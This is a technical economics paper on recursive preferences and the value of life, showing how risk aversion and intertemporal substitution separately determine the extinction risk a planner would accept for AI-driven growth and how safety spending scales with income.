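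A modeller can avoid this problem by letting d grow with wealth. *Mortality and Healthcare* (2020), by Aurand and Huang, treats death as the loss of a fixed fraction of wealth, with the rest going to heirs. If the heirs receive one-seventh and γ is 2, a 1 percent risk of death is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, for rich and poor alike. Martin and Pindyck get the same effect by converting deaths into proportional losses of consumption. This makes some sense for a single household, but an extinction leaves no heirs, and it's hard to see why the end of humanity should be equivalent to a higher living standard merely because people were richer beforehand.

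### The dispute over γ below one

The case for d = 0 and γ below 1 starts from a defect in time-separable models. In these models, a ψ of 0.5 requires a γ of 2, which on Jones's numbers implies that anyone living on less than $5,700 a year, as billions of people do, would be better off dead. Cordoba and Ripoll, in *Beyond expected utility in the economics of health and longevity*, object that the standard model can make poor people place a negative value on their own lives. Recursive preferences allow ψ to stay low while γ falls below 1, making life better than death at any positive consumption. The published version, *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (2017), argues that such preferences remain homothetic at low ψ without implying implausible values of life.

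Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2013), in *Health and (Other) Asset Holdings*, had already used preferences of this kind to study health spending and investment together. They let risk aversion differ between sources of risk, so they can set γ below 1 for the risk of death without also assuming low aversion to financial risk.

The reply came in *A Comment on Two Recent Contributions on the Value of Life* (2016), which Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand reissued in 2018 as *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life*. They show that if ψ is below 1 and mortality is realistic, the only solution to the recursion is V = 0, whatever people consume.

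Suppose that nobody lives past 110. At 110 the future is certain to be worth zero. When ψ is below 1, the average of current consumption and a future worth zero is also zero, however much the person consumes, so V is zero. At 109, death and survival both lead to a future worth zero, so V is zero again, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier age back to birth.

Removing the maximum age does not solve the problem. With d = 0, the chance of survival multiplies the weight on the future, which becomes

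θ·(1−p)^((1−1/ψ)/(1−γ)).

When ψ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a higher risk of death increases the weight. With ψ = 0.5, γ = 5/6 and θ = 0.98, the weight passes 1 once the yearly risk exceeds a third of a percent, a level Americans reach in middle age. From then on, each year gets more weight than the one before. If mortality stays above that level, the total diverges and V is zero unless consumption grows fast enough.

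Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour avoid this problem by assuming that mortality stays low at every age. Cordoba and Ripoll add a health variable that declines with age, which offsets the growing weight on later years. Bommier and colleagues object that when ψ is below 1, better health makes people worse off in Cordoba and Ripoll's model.

Later work has not clearly resolved the dispute. Aurand and Huang note that their existence theorem could extend to γ and ψ both below 1, but only for plans that meet certain growth conditions, and they do not work out that case. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2021), in *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint*, still set utility at death to zero, and estimate a VSL of about $5 million from American household data. *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life* (2024), a newer paper from Bommier's group with the same main title, concludes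 that homothetic preferences require ψ above 1 as well as γ below 1. The disagreement is partly empirical, since Aurand and Huang regard a ψ above 1 as widely accepted, whereas Bommier and colleagues consider values below 1 the relevant case.

Humanity has no maximum age, and its yearly risk of extinction need not rise over time. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation the hazard stays below 0.2 percent, which is itself below the level at which the weight passes 1. The zero-utility result is therefore a weaker objection to a planner who fears extinction than to a model of an ageing person. But the planner still behaves strangely, giving up more today for later generations because they are less likely to exist. A constant hazard of 0.2 percent, for example, lowers the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. If the hazard stays forever at Jones's illustrative 1 percent a year,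 V is zero even when consumption grows by 2 percent a year.

### Saving a cake for a day that may never come

Bommier and colleagues show the strangeness with a small example. A person has a cake that she can eat now or in a second period, which she may not live to see. There is no interest and, to keep the numbers simple, no discounting. The example ends after the second period and ignores her eventual death, which would otherwise reduce V to zero.

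She would eat everything now if she knew she would die, and save half if she knew she would live, so saving more than half is a mistake in either case. The table gives the share she actually saves when ψ is 0.5.

| Chance of surviving | γ = 0.5, d = 0 | γ = 2 (time-separable) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 49% |
| 50% | 67% | 41% |
| 10% | 91% | 24% |
| 1% | 99% | 9% |

With γ = 0.5, a person who is almost certain to die saves almost the entire cake. Armstrong, Buescu and Dalby (2024), in *Optimal post-retirement investment under longevity risk in collective funds*, derive a formula for pensioners with the same pattern. If investments earn nothing and a pensioner with these parameters has a 50 percent chance of surviving each year, she plans to double her consumption each year.

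Armstrong and colleagues blame the combination of parameters, arguing that Epstein–Zin preferences do not capture the ordinary idea of risk aversion when γ is below 1/ψ. They start from lifetime satisfaction, the sum that a person maximises when there is no risk, which depends on ψ alone. With ψ = 0.5, the satisfaction from permanent consumption of W is proportional to −1/W. On that scale, a coin toss between W = 1 and W = 3 gives an average satisfaction of −0.67, which is worse than the −0.625 from a certain 1.6. But a person with γ = 1 values the toss as much as a certain 1.73, so she chooses it over the 1.6. She accepts a gamble that lowers her expected satisfaction, even though γ = 1 counts as risk averse.

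The parameter γ accurately measures her aversion to proportional gambles over permanent consumption, since she values a coin toss with an average of 2 at only 1.73. But it misstates her attitude to risk on the scale of lifetime satisfaction, where she loves risk, as does anyone with γ below 1/ψ, including a person with γ = 1.5 and ψ = 0.5. The choice of scale matters most for death, because at ψ = 0.5 and d = 0 dying has a satisfaction of minus infinity. Only a strong taste for risk on that scale then stops a small chance of death from outweighing every other outcome.

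### Monotone preferences

Saving more than half of the cake violates monotonicity. An agent with monotone preferences never chooses an action when another would be better in every possible state. Time-separable preferences always meet this condition. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) characterises all the recursive preferences that meet it. Within the Epstein–Zin family, only the time-separable case and the case ψ = 1 do.

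A violation can occur without death. One example has γ = ψ = 0.5 and two equally weighted periods with a coin toss between them. Plan A offers more consumption now and less later than plan B.

| | Now | Later, if unlucky | Later, if lucky | Value if surely unlucky | Value if surely lucky | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1.14 | 0.91 | 4.75 | 1.01 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| Plan B | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.60 |

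This person chooses plan B even though plan A is better whichever way the coin lands. The certainty equivalent is calculated over future payoffs alone, without the consumption that comes with them today.

The practical importance of the failure of monotonicity varies. In *Risk Aversion and Life-Cycle Savings*, LeGrand describes it as having little impact in that setting, and treats giving up homotheticity as the step that the value of life makes unavoidable. The cake example is much more extreme. For choices about extinction, a planner who knowingly picks an option that is worse in every state is at least a poor guide to policy.

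### The risk-sensitive alternative

Risk-sensitive preferences, which Hansen and Sargent introduced in 1995, are monotone and still separate the two attitudes. According to Bommier and colleagues, they are the only preferences in the standard recursive class that do both. The recursion is

U = (1−θ)·u(c) − (θ/k)·log E[e^(−k·U′)],

where U is lifetime utility and U′ is its value next period. The curvature of u(c) determines ψ. The parameter k measures extra aversion to risk in lifetime utility, and as k approaches zero the model becomes time-separable. *Stochastic Optimal Growth Model with Risk Sensitive Preferences* (2015) applies the same recursion to a standard model of economic growth under uncertainty.

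The exponential gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Suppose survival has a utility of 6, death has a utility of 0, and the chance of death is 1 percent. A time-separable planner loses 0.06 from the risk. With k = 0.2 the loss is 0.11, and with k = 1 it is 1.6. Bommier and colleagues consider a 65-year-old American who can have an operation that carries a 5 percent risk of immediate death but lengthens life if it succeeds. To accept, she requires an overall gain in life expectancy of four months if k is zero, and twelve months with the k they estimate.

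In the cake problem, a more risk-averse person now saves less. Suppose that u(c) is 7 − 1/c, the cake is large enough to provide today's consumption in both periods, and the chance of survival is 50 percent. A person with k = 0.2 saves 33 percent of the cake, compared with 41 percent when k is zero. She saves less because an early death is the worse outcome, and eating more in the first period makes it less bad.

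Adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome, including death, changes no choices in this model. If the constant is 10, the exponential turns it into a common factor and the logarithm turns it back into 10. Setting the utility of death to zero is therefore a convention here too, though raising the utility of life alone does change choices.

The power function in the Epstein–Zin certainty equivalent, by contrast, makes the attitude to risk depend on the zero point. At γ = 0.5, an even gamble between 0 and 4 is worth 1. If both outcomes rise by 5, the gamble is worth 6.9, not 6. This dependence is why the choice of d has such drastic effects.

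The two families overlap at ψ = 1. Taking logarithms of the Epstein–Zin recursion then gives the risk-sensitive one, with k equal to γ − 1. At other values of ψ, risk-sensitive preferences are not homothetic, and no single γ describes them. If marginal utility is c^(−1/ψ), relative risk aversion over permanent consumption is

1/ψ + k·c^(1−1/ψ).

With ψ = 0.5 and k = 0.2, relative risk aversion is 2.2 at today's consumption and 2.02 at ten times that level, so a rich planner treats gambles over consumption almost as a time-separable planner would. But at both levels, a 1 percent risk of death lowers utility by about twice as much as it would if k were zero.

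## Which parameter limits the extinction risk worth taking

A planner who can gamble once on a dangerous technology has to value the growth it offers and then weigh that value against the risk of extinction. No published model of AI and extinction appears to use separate parameters for these two steps. The cutoffs below are therefore new calculations, which add recursive preferences to Jones's models.

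Jones's first model gives the same results under Epstein–Zin preferences, and its γ measures only risk aversion. Survivors consume a constant amount forever, and the constant-consumption equivalent W of such a path is that amount whatever ψ is, so ψ drops out. A planner with γ = 1 still runs the AI for 40 years and a planner with γ = 2 for four and a half, even if both have the same ψ.

### A cutoff with two parameters

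In his second model consumption grows, so ψ matters. The value of a growing path is the expression Jones's model implies, with 1/ψ in place of γ:

W/c₀ = [1 + (1/ψ − 1)·g/r]^(1/(1/ψ − 1)), or e^(g/r) when ψ = 1.

Here r is the effective discount rate, which is 2 percent in Jones's calibration. For growth of 2 and 10 percent, the multiples are again 2 and 6 when ψ is 0.5, and 2.7 and 148 when ψ is 1. When ψ is 1.5, growth of 2 percent is worth 3.4 times today's consumption. Growth of 10 percent is as good as infinite consumption at any ψ of 1.25 or more, because the value of future consumption then grows at least as fast as the planner discounts it.

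The death-equivalent level d comes from the value of life. If v is 6, a planner who consumes c₀ forever would permanently give up 0.6 percent of consumption to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of death today. An Epstein–Zin planner does so when

(c₀/d)^(γ−1) = 1 + (γ−1)·v, or c₀/d = e^v when γ = 1.

When one gamble settles everything, this planner maximises the average of h(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log x when γ = 1. Let W₀ be the value of the future without AI and W₁ its value if AI succeeds. The planner is indifferent when (1−δ)·h(W₁) + δ·h(d) equals h(W₀), so the cutoff is

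δ* = [h(W₁) − h(W₀)] / [h(W₁) − h(d)].

ψ affects only W₀ and W₁, while γ affects h and d.

The formula assumes that the planner learns immediately whether humanity survives. If the danger arrived over many years, the planner would adjust for risk in each of them, and ψ would help determine how much the later dangers count. The formula also folds individual mortality into r, as Jones does. Because W measures a standard of living and not a length of life, two hundred years at today's consumption have the same W as one hundred, so the formula cannot handle an AI that halves mortality. Finally, v stays at 6 for every pair of parameters, an assumption that matters a good deal.

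### When the prize is infinite consumption

For a singularity and γ above 1, h(W₁) is zero and the cutoff simplifies to

δ* = (d/W₀)^(γ−1).

With γ = 2 and ψ = 0.5, d is one-seventh of today's consumption and W₀ is twice today's consumption, so the cutoff is 1/14, or 7.1 percent, which is Jones's figure. In the table, 100% means that the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

| γ | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 1.5 |
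|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 58% | 57% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 15% | 14% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Nearly all the variation in the extinction risk worth taking comes from γ. A higher ψ makes the planner somewhat more cautious, because it raises the value of the ordinary growth that the gamble puts at risk without raising the value of infinite consumption.

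The highest extinction risk that Jones's time-separable planner would accept falls from 7.1 to 2.6 percent when γ rises from 2 to 3. But that change also lowers ψ from a half to a third. Raising γ alone would reduce the cutoff to 1.9 percent, while lowering ψ alone would increase it to 8.2 percent, so the fall in ψ offsets part of the effect of greater risk aversion.

Jones traces the willingness to take enormous risks to unbounded flow utility, as do Growiec and Prettner. This explanation no longer holds under Epstein–Zin preferences when ψ and γ are set separately. For a planner with ψ = 1.5 and γ = 2, the benefits of consumption are unbounded when comparing riskless paths, yet the planner accepts a risk of only 4.2 percent. With ψ = 0.5 and γ = 1, those benefits are bounded, but the planner accepts any risk. To limit the risk a planner will accept, h must be bounded, and whether it is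 depends on γ.

The planner with ψ = 0.5 and γ = 1 is strange, though. Its lifetime satisfaction, measured here as −1/W, is −0.5 under ordinary growth, 0 with infinite consumption and about −403 with death. It would accept a 99 percent chance of death for a 1 percent chance of gaining 0.5. This is an unlimited form of the love of risk that Armstrong and colleagues criticise. It's hard to see why anyone would want this planner to decide about extinction.

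### When the prize is faster growth

If AI raises growth to 10 percent without a singularity, ψ can matter more.

| γ | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 36% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

In a time-separable model, going from log utility to γ = 2, which raises γ and lowers ψ together, reduces the cutoff from 36 to 4.9 percent. Raising γ alone produces nearly the same drop, to 5.2 percent, while lowering ψ alone reduces the cutoff only to 14 percent.

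At γ = 1 the planner cares about the ratio of W₁ to W₀. That ratio is 55 when ψ is 1 and only 3 when ψ is 0.5, so a strong preference for smooth consumption removes most of the gain from fast growth. At γ = 2 the planner cares about how far each future falls short of infinite consumption, and this shortfall is proportional to 1/W. The shortfall for death is 7. With ψ = 0.5, it is 0.50 for ordinary growth and 0.17 for fast growth, a gain of 0.33. With ψ = 1, it is 0.37 and 0.01, a gain of 0.36. The higher ψ makes fast growth far more valuable in terms of consumption, but the gain barely changes because the shortfall under fast growth was already small and the shortfall under ordinary growth also shrinks.

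Greater patience can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When r falls from 2 to 0.55 percent, the lower rate that Jones considers, γ determines the direction of the change and ψ affects mainly its size. With γ = 1, the cutoff for 10 percent growth rises from 36 to 60 percent if ψ is 1, and from 14 to 16 percent if ψ is 0.5. With γ = 2, it falls from 5.2 to 0.4 percent if ψ is 1, and from 4.9 to 2.4 percent if ψ is 0.5.

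### What people pay today, and what they expect tomorrow

All these figures keep v at 6, but recursive preferences allow more than one way to do that. In a time-separable model, v depends on a single year's consumption, so expected growth does not affect it. In a recursive model, the payment for a small cut in risk depends on the whole future the person stands to lose. The calculations so far set d by assuming constant consumption, although the planner then expects growth of 2 percent.

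The mismatch is small for Jones's planner. At consumption of $40,000, the implied VSL on the growing path is about $13 million with γ = 2 and ψ = 0.5, and $14 million with γ = ψ = 1. It falls to $7 million with γ = 1 and ψ = 0.5, and rises to $36 million with γ = 2 and ψ = 1, well above the roughly $10 million Jones takes from the evidence.

If we instead choose d so that every planner has a VSL of $13 million on the growing path, the cutoffs for 10 percent growth are quite different.

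| γ | ψ | v = 6 at constant consumption | VSL of $13 million with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 5.2% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Now ψ matters at γ = 2 as well, and lowering ψ alone reduces the log planner's cutoff by more than raising γ alone does. This is because someone with a low ψ who expects to get richer is especially reluctant to give up consumption today. If she still pays as much for safety as someone with a higher ψ, she must value her life more highly relative to her standard of living.

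For a singularity with γ = 2, the cutoff now rises with ψ, from 7.1 percent at ψ = 0.5 to 13 percent at ψ = 1 and 19 percent at ψ = 1.5, whereas under the previous calibration it fell from 7.1 to 4.2 percent. With γ = 1, the planner still accepts any risk short of certain extinction. So γ alone still determines whether infinite consumption could justify any such risk, but the claim that ψ hardly matters at γ = 2 no longer holds.

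Calibrating to a growing path is closer to the evidence, since VSL studies measure what people pay out of their current income, but it requires a guess about how much growth those people expect. Calibrating at constant consumption avoids that guess and makes comparison with Jones easier, so the risk-sensitive cutoffs below are calibrated that way.

### Risk aversion over lifetime utility

Risk-sensitive preferences put a limit on the gamble in a different way. Let U₀ be lifetime utility without AI and U₁ lifetime utility if AI succeeds, with death at zero. Each is the utility of the path's constant-consumption equivalent, u(W). The cutoff is

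δ* = [e^(−k·U₀) − e^(−k·U₁)] / [1 − e^(−k·U₁)].

Either parameter can now keep the cutoff for a singularity below 100 percent. If ψ is below 1, u(c) has a ceiling, so U₁ is finite even with infinite consumption, and the planner needs no extra risk aversion. If utility is logarithmic, U₁ is infinite, but any k above zero makes e^(−k·U₁) vanish and leaves a cutoff of e^(−k·U₀). Matching v requires e^(k·u(c₀)) = 1 + k·v. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, the cutoff for a singularity under log utility is therefore

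δ* = 1/(1 + k·v).

With k = 1 and v = 6, this is 1/7, or about 14.3 percent. Ordinary growth of 2 percent lowers it to 5.3 percent. The value is the same for an Epstein–Zin planner with γ = 2 and ψ = 1, because the two forms coincide at ψ = 1.

| ψ | k | γ at today's consumption | 10% growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 25% | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
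| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.6% | 3.6% |

At ψ = 0.5, raising the risk-sensitive planner's k from 0 to 1 lowers the highest extinction risk worth taking for a singularity from 7.1 to 3.6 percent. For an Epstein–Zin planner whose relative risk aversion, γ, is also 3 today, the cutoff is 1.9 percent. As consumption grows, the Epstein–Zin planner's relative risk aversion stays at 3, while the risk-sensitive planner's falls towards 2.

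The parameter k has a much larger effect in the closest published precedent, a study of climate catastrophe. In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014) let greenhouse gases raise the hazard rate of an irreversible collapse, after which welfare no longer depends on earlier actions. They compare ordinary discounted utility with a "multiplicative" model, which applies an exponential to lifetime utility and has no pure preference for the present. The published version (2015) treats the two models as opposite extremes of risk-sensitive preferences. The models reproduce the same economy when the risk of collapse does not depend on pollution, but when it does, switching to the multiplicative model affects climate policy about as much as multiplying the hazard by 100.

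They hold the interest rate fixed across the two models, but not the value of life. With constant consumption and a constant hazard, their formulas imply that the multiplicative planner pays more for a small cut in risk, by a factor equal to the total discount rate divided by the hazard. If the planner discounts at 1 percent a year and the hazard is 0.01 percent, that factor is 100. Jones's model behaves similarly if ū stays at 7 while k rises from 0 to 1. The value of a year of life, v, jumps from 6 to about 400 years of consumption, and the highest extinction risk worth taking for a singularity drops to 0.06 percent. Most of that caution comes from the higher value placed on reducing small risks, which can be checked against evidence on the VSL. If v is instead fixed at 6, only the planner's attitude to large gambles changes, and the cutoff stays at 3.6 percent.

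Risk-sensitive preferences can also limit the risk worth taking for longer lives, because they apply to total lifetime utility. Jones's planner with γ = 2 accepts up to a 29 percent risk for an AI that brings 10 percent growth and halves mortality. With v still 6, the cutoff falls to 19 percent if k is 0.2 and to 6.5 percent if k is 1. These two cutoffs are calculated by applying k to total discounted well-being on the same scale in both futures, and like Jones's they count the larger population. The diminishing value of consumption can do little to limit a gamble on longer life. The limit can come instead from aversion to risk in lifetime utility, which time-separable models assume to be zero.

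### Where the two recursive forms disagree

The two forms can be compared by giving both planners the same ψ and the same γ at today's consumption, which requires k = γ − 1/ψ. If γ is above 1, both planners refuse a singularity once the risk is high enough. If γ is 1 or less, the Epstein–Zin planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. The risk-sensitive planner does so only if ψ is at least 1 and γ is no higher than 1/ψ.

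The conflict is therefore clearest where γ and ψ are both below 1, and it extends to γ = 1. With γ = 1 and ψ = 0.9, for example, the risk-sensitive planner accepts a risk of at most 68 percent. At lower values of ψ, the two planners cannot be compared at such a low γ, because it requires a negative k, and a planner with a negative k cannot value a year of life at more than −1/k years of consumption. With v = 6 and ψ = 0.5, γ must exceed 1.83. A risk-sensitive planner with these values of v and ψ never accepts more than about an 8 percent risk for a singularity, whatever its k, while an Epstein–Zin planner might accept any risk.

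The risk-sensitive and Epstein–Zin cutoffs also conflict when ψ is above 1 and γ lies between 1/ψ and 1. With γ = 1 and ψ = 1.5, the cutoff for a singularity is 20 percent under risk-sensitive preferences and 100 percent under Epstein–Zin. This matters for anyone who wants homothetic preferences, because under the restrictions in *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application to Epidemics* (2024), matching v = 6 means γ = 5/6 with ψ above 1. A planner with those preferences would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity, or even for 10 percent growth if ψ is at least 1.25. A risk-sensitive planner with γ = 5/6 today and ψ = 1.5 would accept at most a 39 percent risk for a singularity.

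Monotonicity, the usual argument for the risk-sensitive form, does not favour it over the Epstein–Zin form here. Bommier and colleagues found that Epstein–Zin preferences can violate monotonicity, but those violations cannot occur in this gamble, because the planner learns the outcome before consuming anything and h(W) is higher in every state where W is higher. Household behaviour may not help much in choosing between the forms either. Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand (2016, *A Bird in the Hand is Worth Two in the Grave*) fitted both to the same level of savings at age 45 and found that they gave similar results for saving and investment over a lifetime.

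The forms differ in how they extend today's risk aversion to much greater wealth. An Epstein–Zin planner with γ = 1 values every doubling of permanent consumption equally, however high consumption already is. For the risk-sensitive planner with the same γ today and ψ = 1.5, relative risk aversion rises to 4 at a thousand times today's consumption. With ψ = 0.9, it never exceeds 1.11, but even that slight rise can be enough to limit the gamble. Whether infinite consumption could justify any risk of extinction thus depends on attitudes to gambles at levels of wealth that nobody has experienced.

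## Which parameter makes safety spending grow with income

Jones's planner decides once whether to adopt a dangerous technology, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner faces a hazard that never quite disappears and chooses every year how much consumption to give up to keep it low. The outcome then depends on how willingness to pay for safety changes as society gets richer, and γ and ψ affect this in different ways.

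### The stake and the price of a sacrifice

The following derivation of this willingness to pay under Epstein–Zin preferences is also new. It holds for small hazards, where the payment is roughly proportional to the risk it removes.

Suppose society consumes c this year and has a small probability p of dying out before the next. If it survives, its future is worth a constant consumption level of W, after allowing for later risks. In the Epstein–Zin certainty equivalent, the risk lowers the value of the future by a fraction p·S, where

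S = [(W/d)^(γ−1) − 1]/(γ−1), or log(W/d) when γ = 1.

The aggregator turns this loss into an amount of current consumption. Losing 1 percent of the future's value is as bad as losing (1/r)·(W/c)^(1−1/ψ) percent of this year's consumption, where r is the discount rate. Multiplying the two gives

M = (1/r) × {[(W/d)^(γ−1) − 1]/(γ−1)} × (W/c)^(1−1/ψ).

The planner will give up a fraction M·p of one year's consumption to remove the risk. If γ = 1/ψ, M is the same as in a time-separable model.

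The expression in curly brackets is the stake, S, which measures how much worse extinction is than survival. The parameter γ determines how fast S grows as the gap between W and d widens. On a path of constant consumption, S equals v, the value of a year of life.

The last factor reflects how willing the planner is to give up consumption today. If ψ is 0.5 and the future is worth twice today's consumption, the factor is one half, because a planner who wants smooth consumption is reluctant to cut it when it is already low compared with what follows. At ψ = 1 the factor is always 1, and when ψ is above 1, a better future makes the planner more willing to give up consumption today.

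*Value of Life and Annuity Demand* (Pashchenko and Porapakkarm, 2020) derives a general VSL formula with the same structure and notes its similarity to one in Cordoba and Ripoll's work. The paper's formula has extra terms for the effect of survival on annuity prices, which matter for an individual but have no obvious counterpart when everyone dies together.

On a steady growth path, W/c is constant, so the price factor is too. When γ is above 1, the share of consumption the planner would pay to remove a given risk therefore eventually grows like c^(γ−1). The table shows what four planners would pay to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of extinction this year. The growth and discount rates are both 2 percent, and d is set so that v is 6 at today's consumption.

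| γ | ψ | Share of this year's consumption, today | After consumption doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17% | 0.18% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33% | 0.68% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90% | 1.9% |

ψ has a large effect on how much the planners pay today, but hardly any on how the payment changes with income. When consumption doubles, both planners with γ = 1 raise the share by about a tenth, and both planners with γ = 2 roughly double it. For small permanent rises in income, the share goes up by γ − 1 + 1/S percent for each 1 percent of extra consumption. This is the earlier formula for the growth of v, with S in place of v. So safety is a luxury at today's income for any γ above five-sixths or so, and ψ changes this only slightly, through the size of W.

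### Long-run survival

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's problem, giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard h by β percent. A planner who spends anything on safety therefore chooses the point where

β·h·M = 1.

As M rises, the hazard falls in inverse proportion. In the long run, consumption grows at a steady rate and W/C settles at a constant. The remaining risk does not change this, because the hazard falls as fast as the stake grows, and the risk reduces the value of the future by the same fraction every year.

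If risk aversion γ is above 1, M grows like C^(γ−1) and the hazard falls exponentially. At γ = 1, M grows only with the logarithm of consumption, and below 1 it can never exceed 1/(1−γ), so the hazard falls too slowly for survival or stops falling. The survival threshold is γ = 1, as in the time-separable model, but here γ measures only risk aversion. The threshold is the same for any elasticity of intertemporal substitution ψ, as long as W is finite.

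A strong preference for smooth consumption does not make up for low risk aversion. With the simulation's other numbers, a planner with ψ = 0.5 and γ = 5/6, the combination that makes preferences homothetic when death counts as zero consumption, lets the hazard settle at about 0.17 percent a year. Humanity would then last another 600 years on average. A planner with ψ = 1.5 and γ = 1.5 cares much less about smoothness but gives humanity a chance of lasting forever.

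ψ does not affect how fast the hazard eventually falls either. That depends on γ and on the technology, through the same formula as in the original model. At γ = 1.5 and the simulation's other values, consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year in the long run and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent, for every ψ. Raising ψ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the long-run hazard at a given level of technology by only about a tenth.

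The effectiveness of safety spending matters more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-targeted spending would cut the risk of catastrophe over the next decade by about a twentieth. This implies a β of roughly 87, compared with 2 in their simulation. If β stayed that high, the hazard would fall by nearly 1 percent a year at γ = 1.5. But the estimate concerns small amounts of spending, so it provides little evidence about whether β would stay that high once society was giving up a large part of its consumption.

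W is finite only if (1−1/ψ) times the growth rate of consumption is below the discount rate. With consumption growth of 0.8 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, this holds for every ψ. If AI raised long-run consumption growth to 4 percent, W would be infinite for ψ of 2 or more. The planner would then place infinite value on survival, and the formula could no longer be used to weigh safety against consumption.

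### The same hazard under risk-sensitive preferences

For a risk-sensitive planner, the corresponding expression is

M = (1/r) × [(e^(k·U) − 1)/k] × c^(1/ψ−1),

where U is the lifetime utility of surviving and death has a utility of zero. If ψ is below 1, U has a ceiling, so the stake eventually stops growing and all further growth in M comes from the price factor. M then grows like c^(1/ψ−1), and k has no effect on the exponent. If ψ equals 1, the stake itself grows like c^k and the price factor is constant.

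The table shows how much this matters for three planners with ψ = 0.5 who each value a year of life at 6 years of consumption today. It gives the value of a year of life at higher levels of constant consumption.

| Planner | Today | 10 times richer | 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive, k = 0 (time-separable) | 6 | 69 | 699 |
| Risk-sensitive, k = 1 | 6 | 162 | 1,784 |
| Epstein–Zin, γ = 3 | 6 | 650 | 65,000 |

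The risk-sensitive planner (k = 1) and the Epstein–Zin planner have the same relative risk aversion today (γ = 3). During the first tenfold rise in consumption, k still affects how fast the value of life grows. During the second, the risk-sensitive planner's value of life rises 11-fold, much like the time-separable planner's, while the Epstein–Zin planner's rises 100-fold. So k eventually makes the risk-sensitive planner pay about two and a half times as much for safety as the time-separable planner, but from then on their payments grow at about the same rate.

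In both forms, the exponent equals the planner's relative risk aversion at very high permanent consumption, minus 1. For a risk-sensitive planner with ψ below 1, that risk aversion is 1/ψ, so ψ, a parameter about timing, determines the long-run demand for safety. If ψ is above 1 and k is positive, risk aversion rises without limit, and M grows faster than any power of consumption.

A risk-sensitive planner therefore passes the survival threshold if ψ is below 1 or k is positive. The forms differ most on a planner with low ψ and γ no higher than 1. Under Epstein–Zin preferences, this planner eventually lets humanity die out, whereas a risk-sensitive planner with the same ψ does not.

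### Booms that do not last

The discussion so far has assumed a permanent rise in income, which makes both the present and the future richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a short boom, in which technology jumps and then returns to its old path. In their time-separable model, the hazard falls during the boom if the planner is already spending on safety and γ is above 1.

With Epstein–Zin preferences, this result depends on ψ. A brief boom does not change the future that extinction would destroy, only how much utility the planner loses by giving up a unit of consumption. Suppose technology doubles for a year, with α = 1 and β = 2 as in the simulation. If ψ is two-thirds, the value implied by the paper's γ of 1.5, the hazard falls by 13 percent during that year. At ψ = 1 it stays the same. At ψ = 1.5 it rises by 15 percent, because the planner uses more of the windfall for consumption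 and does not fully offset the extra danger from better technology. None of these results depends on γ.

ψ also takes over from γ in one of their results on transition risk. Suppose that speeding up technological progress by 1 percent raises the hazard by ζ percent. Faster progress means a higher hazard each year but fewer years at each level of technology. In the time-separable model, if the planner is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk when

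ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1).

A high γ makes this condition harder to meet, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner note may seem odd. They explain that marginal utility rises steeply when a high-γ planner cuts consumption, so the planner responds to the extra danger with only a small cut. This reflects reluctance to give up consumption now. With separate parameters, 1/ψ replaces γ in the condition, so even extreme risk aversion does not make acceleration more dangerous in this respect. The condition then always holds if ψ is 1 or more. With β = 2, the limit on ζ is 3 when ψ is 0.5 and about 1.7 when ψ is 0.25.

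The result relies on their assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. They consider this reasonable for wastewater monitoring, for example, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

### When faster growth is on the way

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the prospect of faster growth makes society safer even before growth speeds up. A richer future is more valuable, so the planner sacrifices more today to protect it. In a time-separable model this always holds, because expecting faster growth raises the value of survival without changing the utility lost by giving up a dollar today.

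Under Epstein–Zin preferences, better prospects raise the stake but also change the price of a sacrifice. If W rises by 1 percent while current consumption stays the same, M changes by

γ − 1/ψ + 1/S percent.

Their claim therefore holds whenever γ is at least 1/ψ. If γ is lower, the claim reverses once the stake S exceeds 1/(1/ψ − γ). If growth is positive and v is 6, S is at least 6 today, so the claim is already reversed for any planner whose 1/ψ exceeds γ by more than about 1/6.

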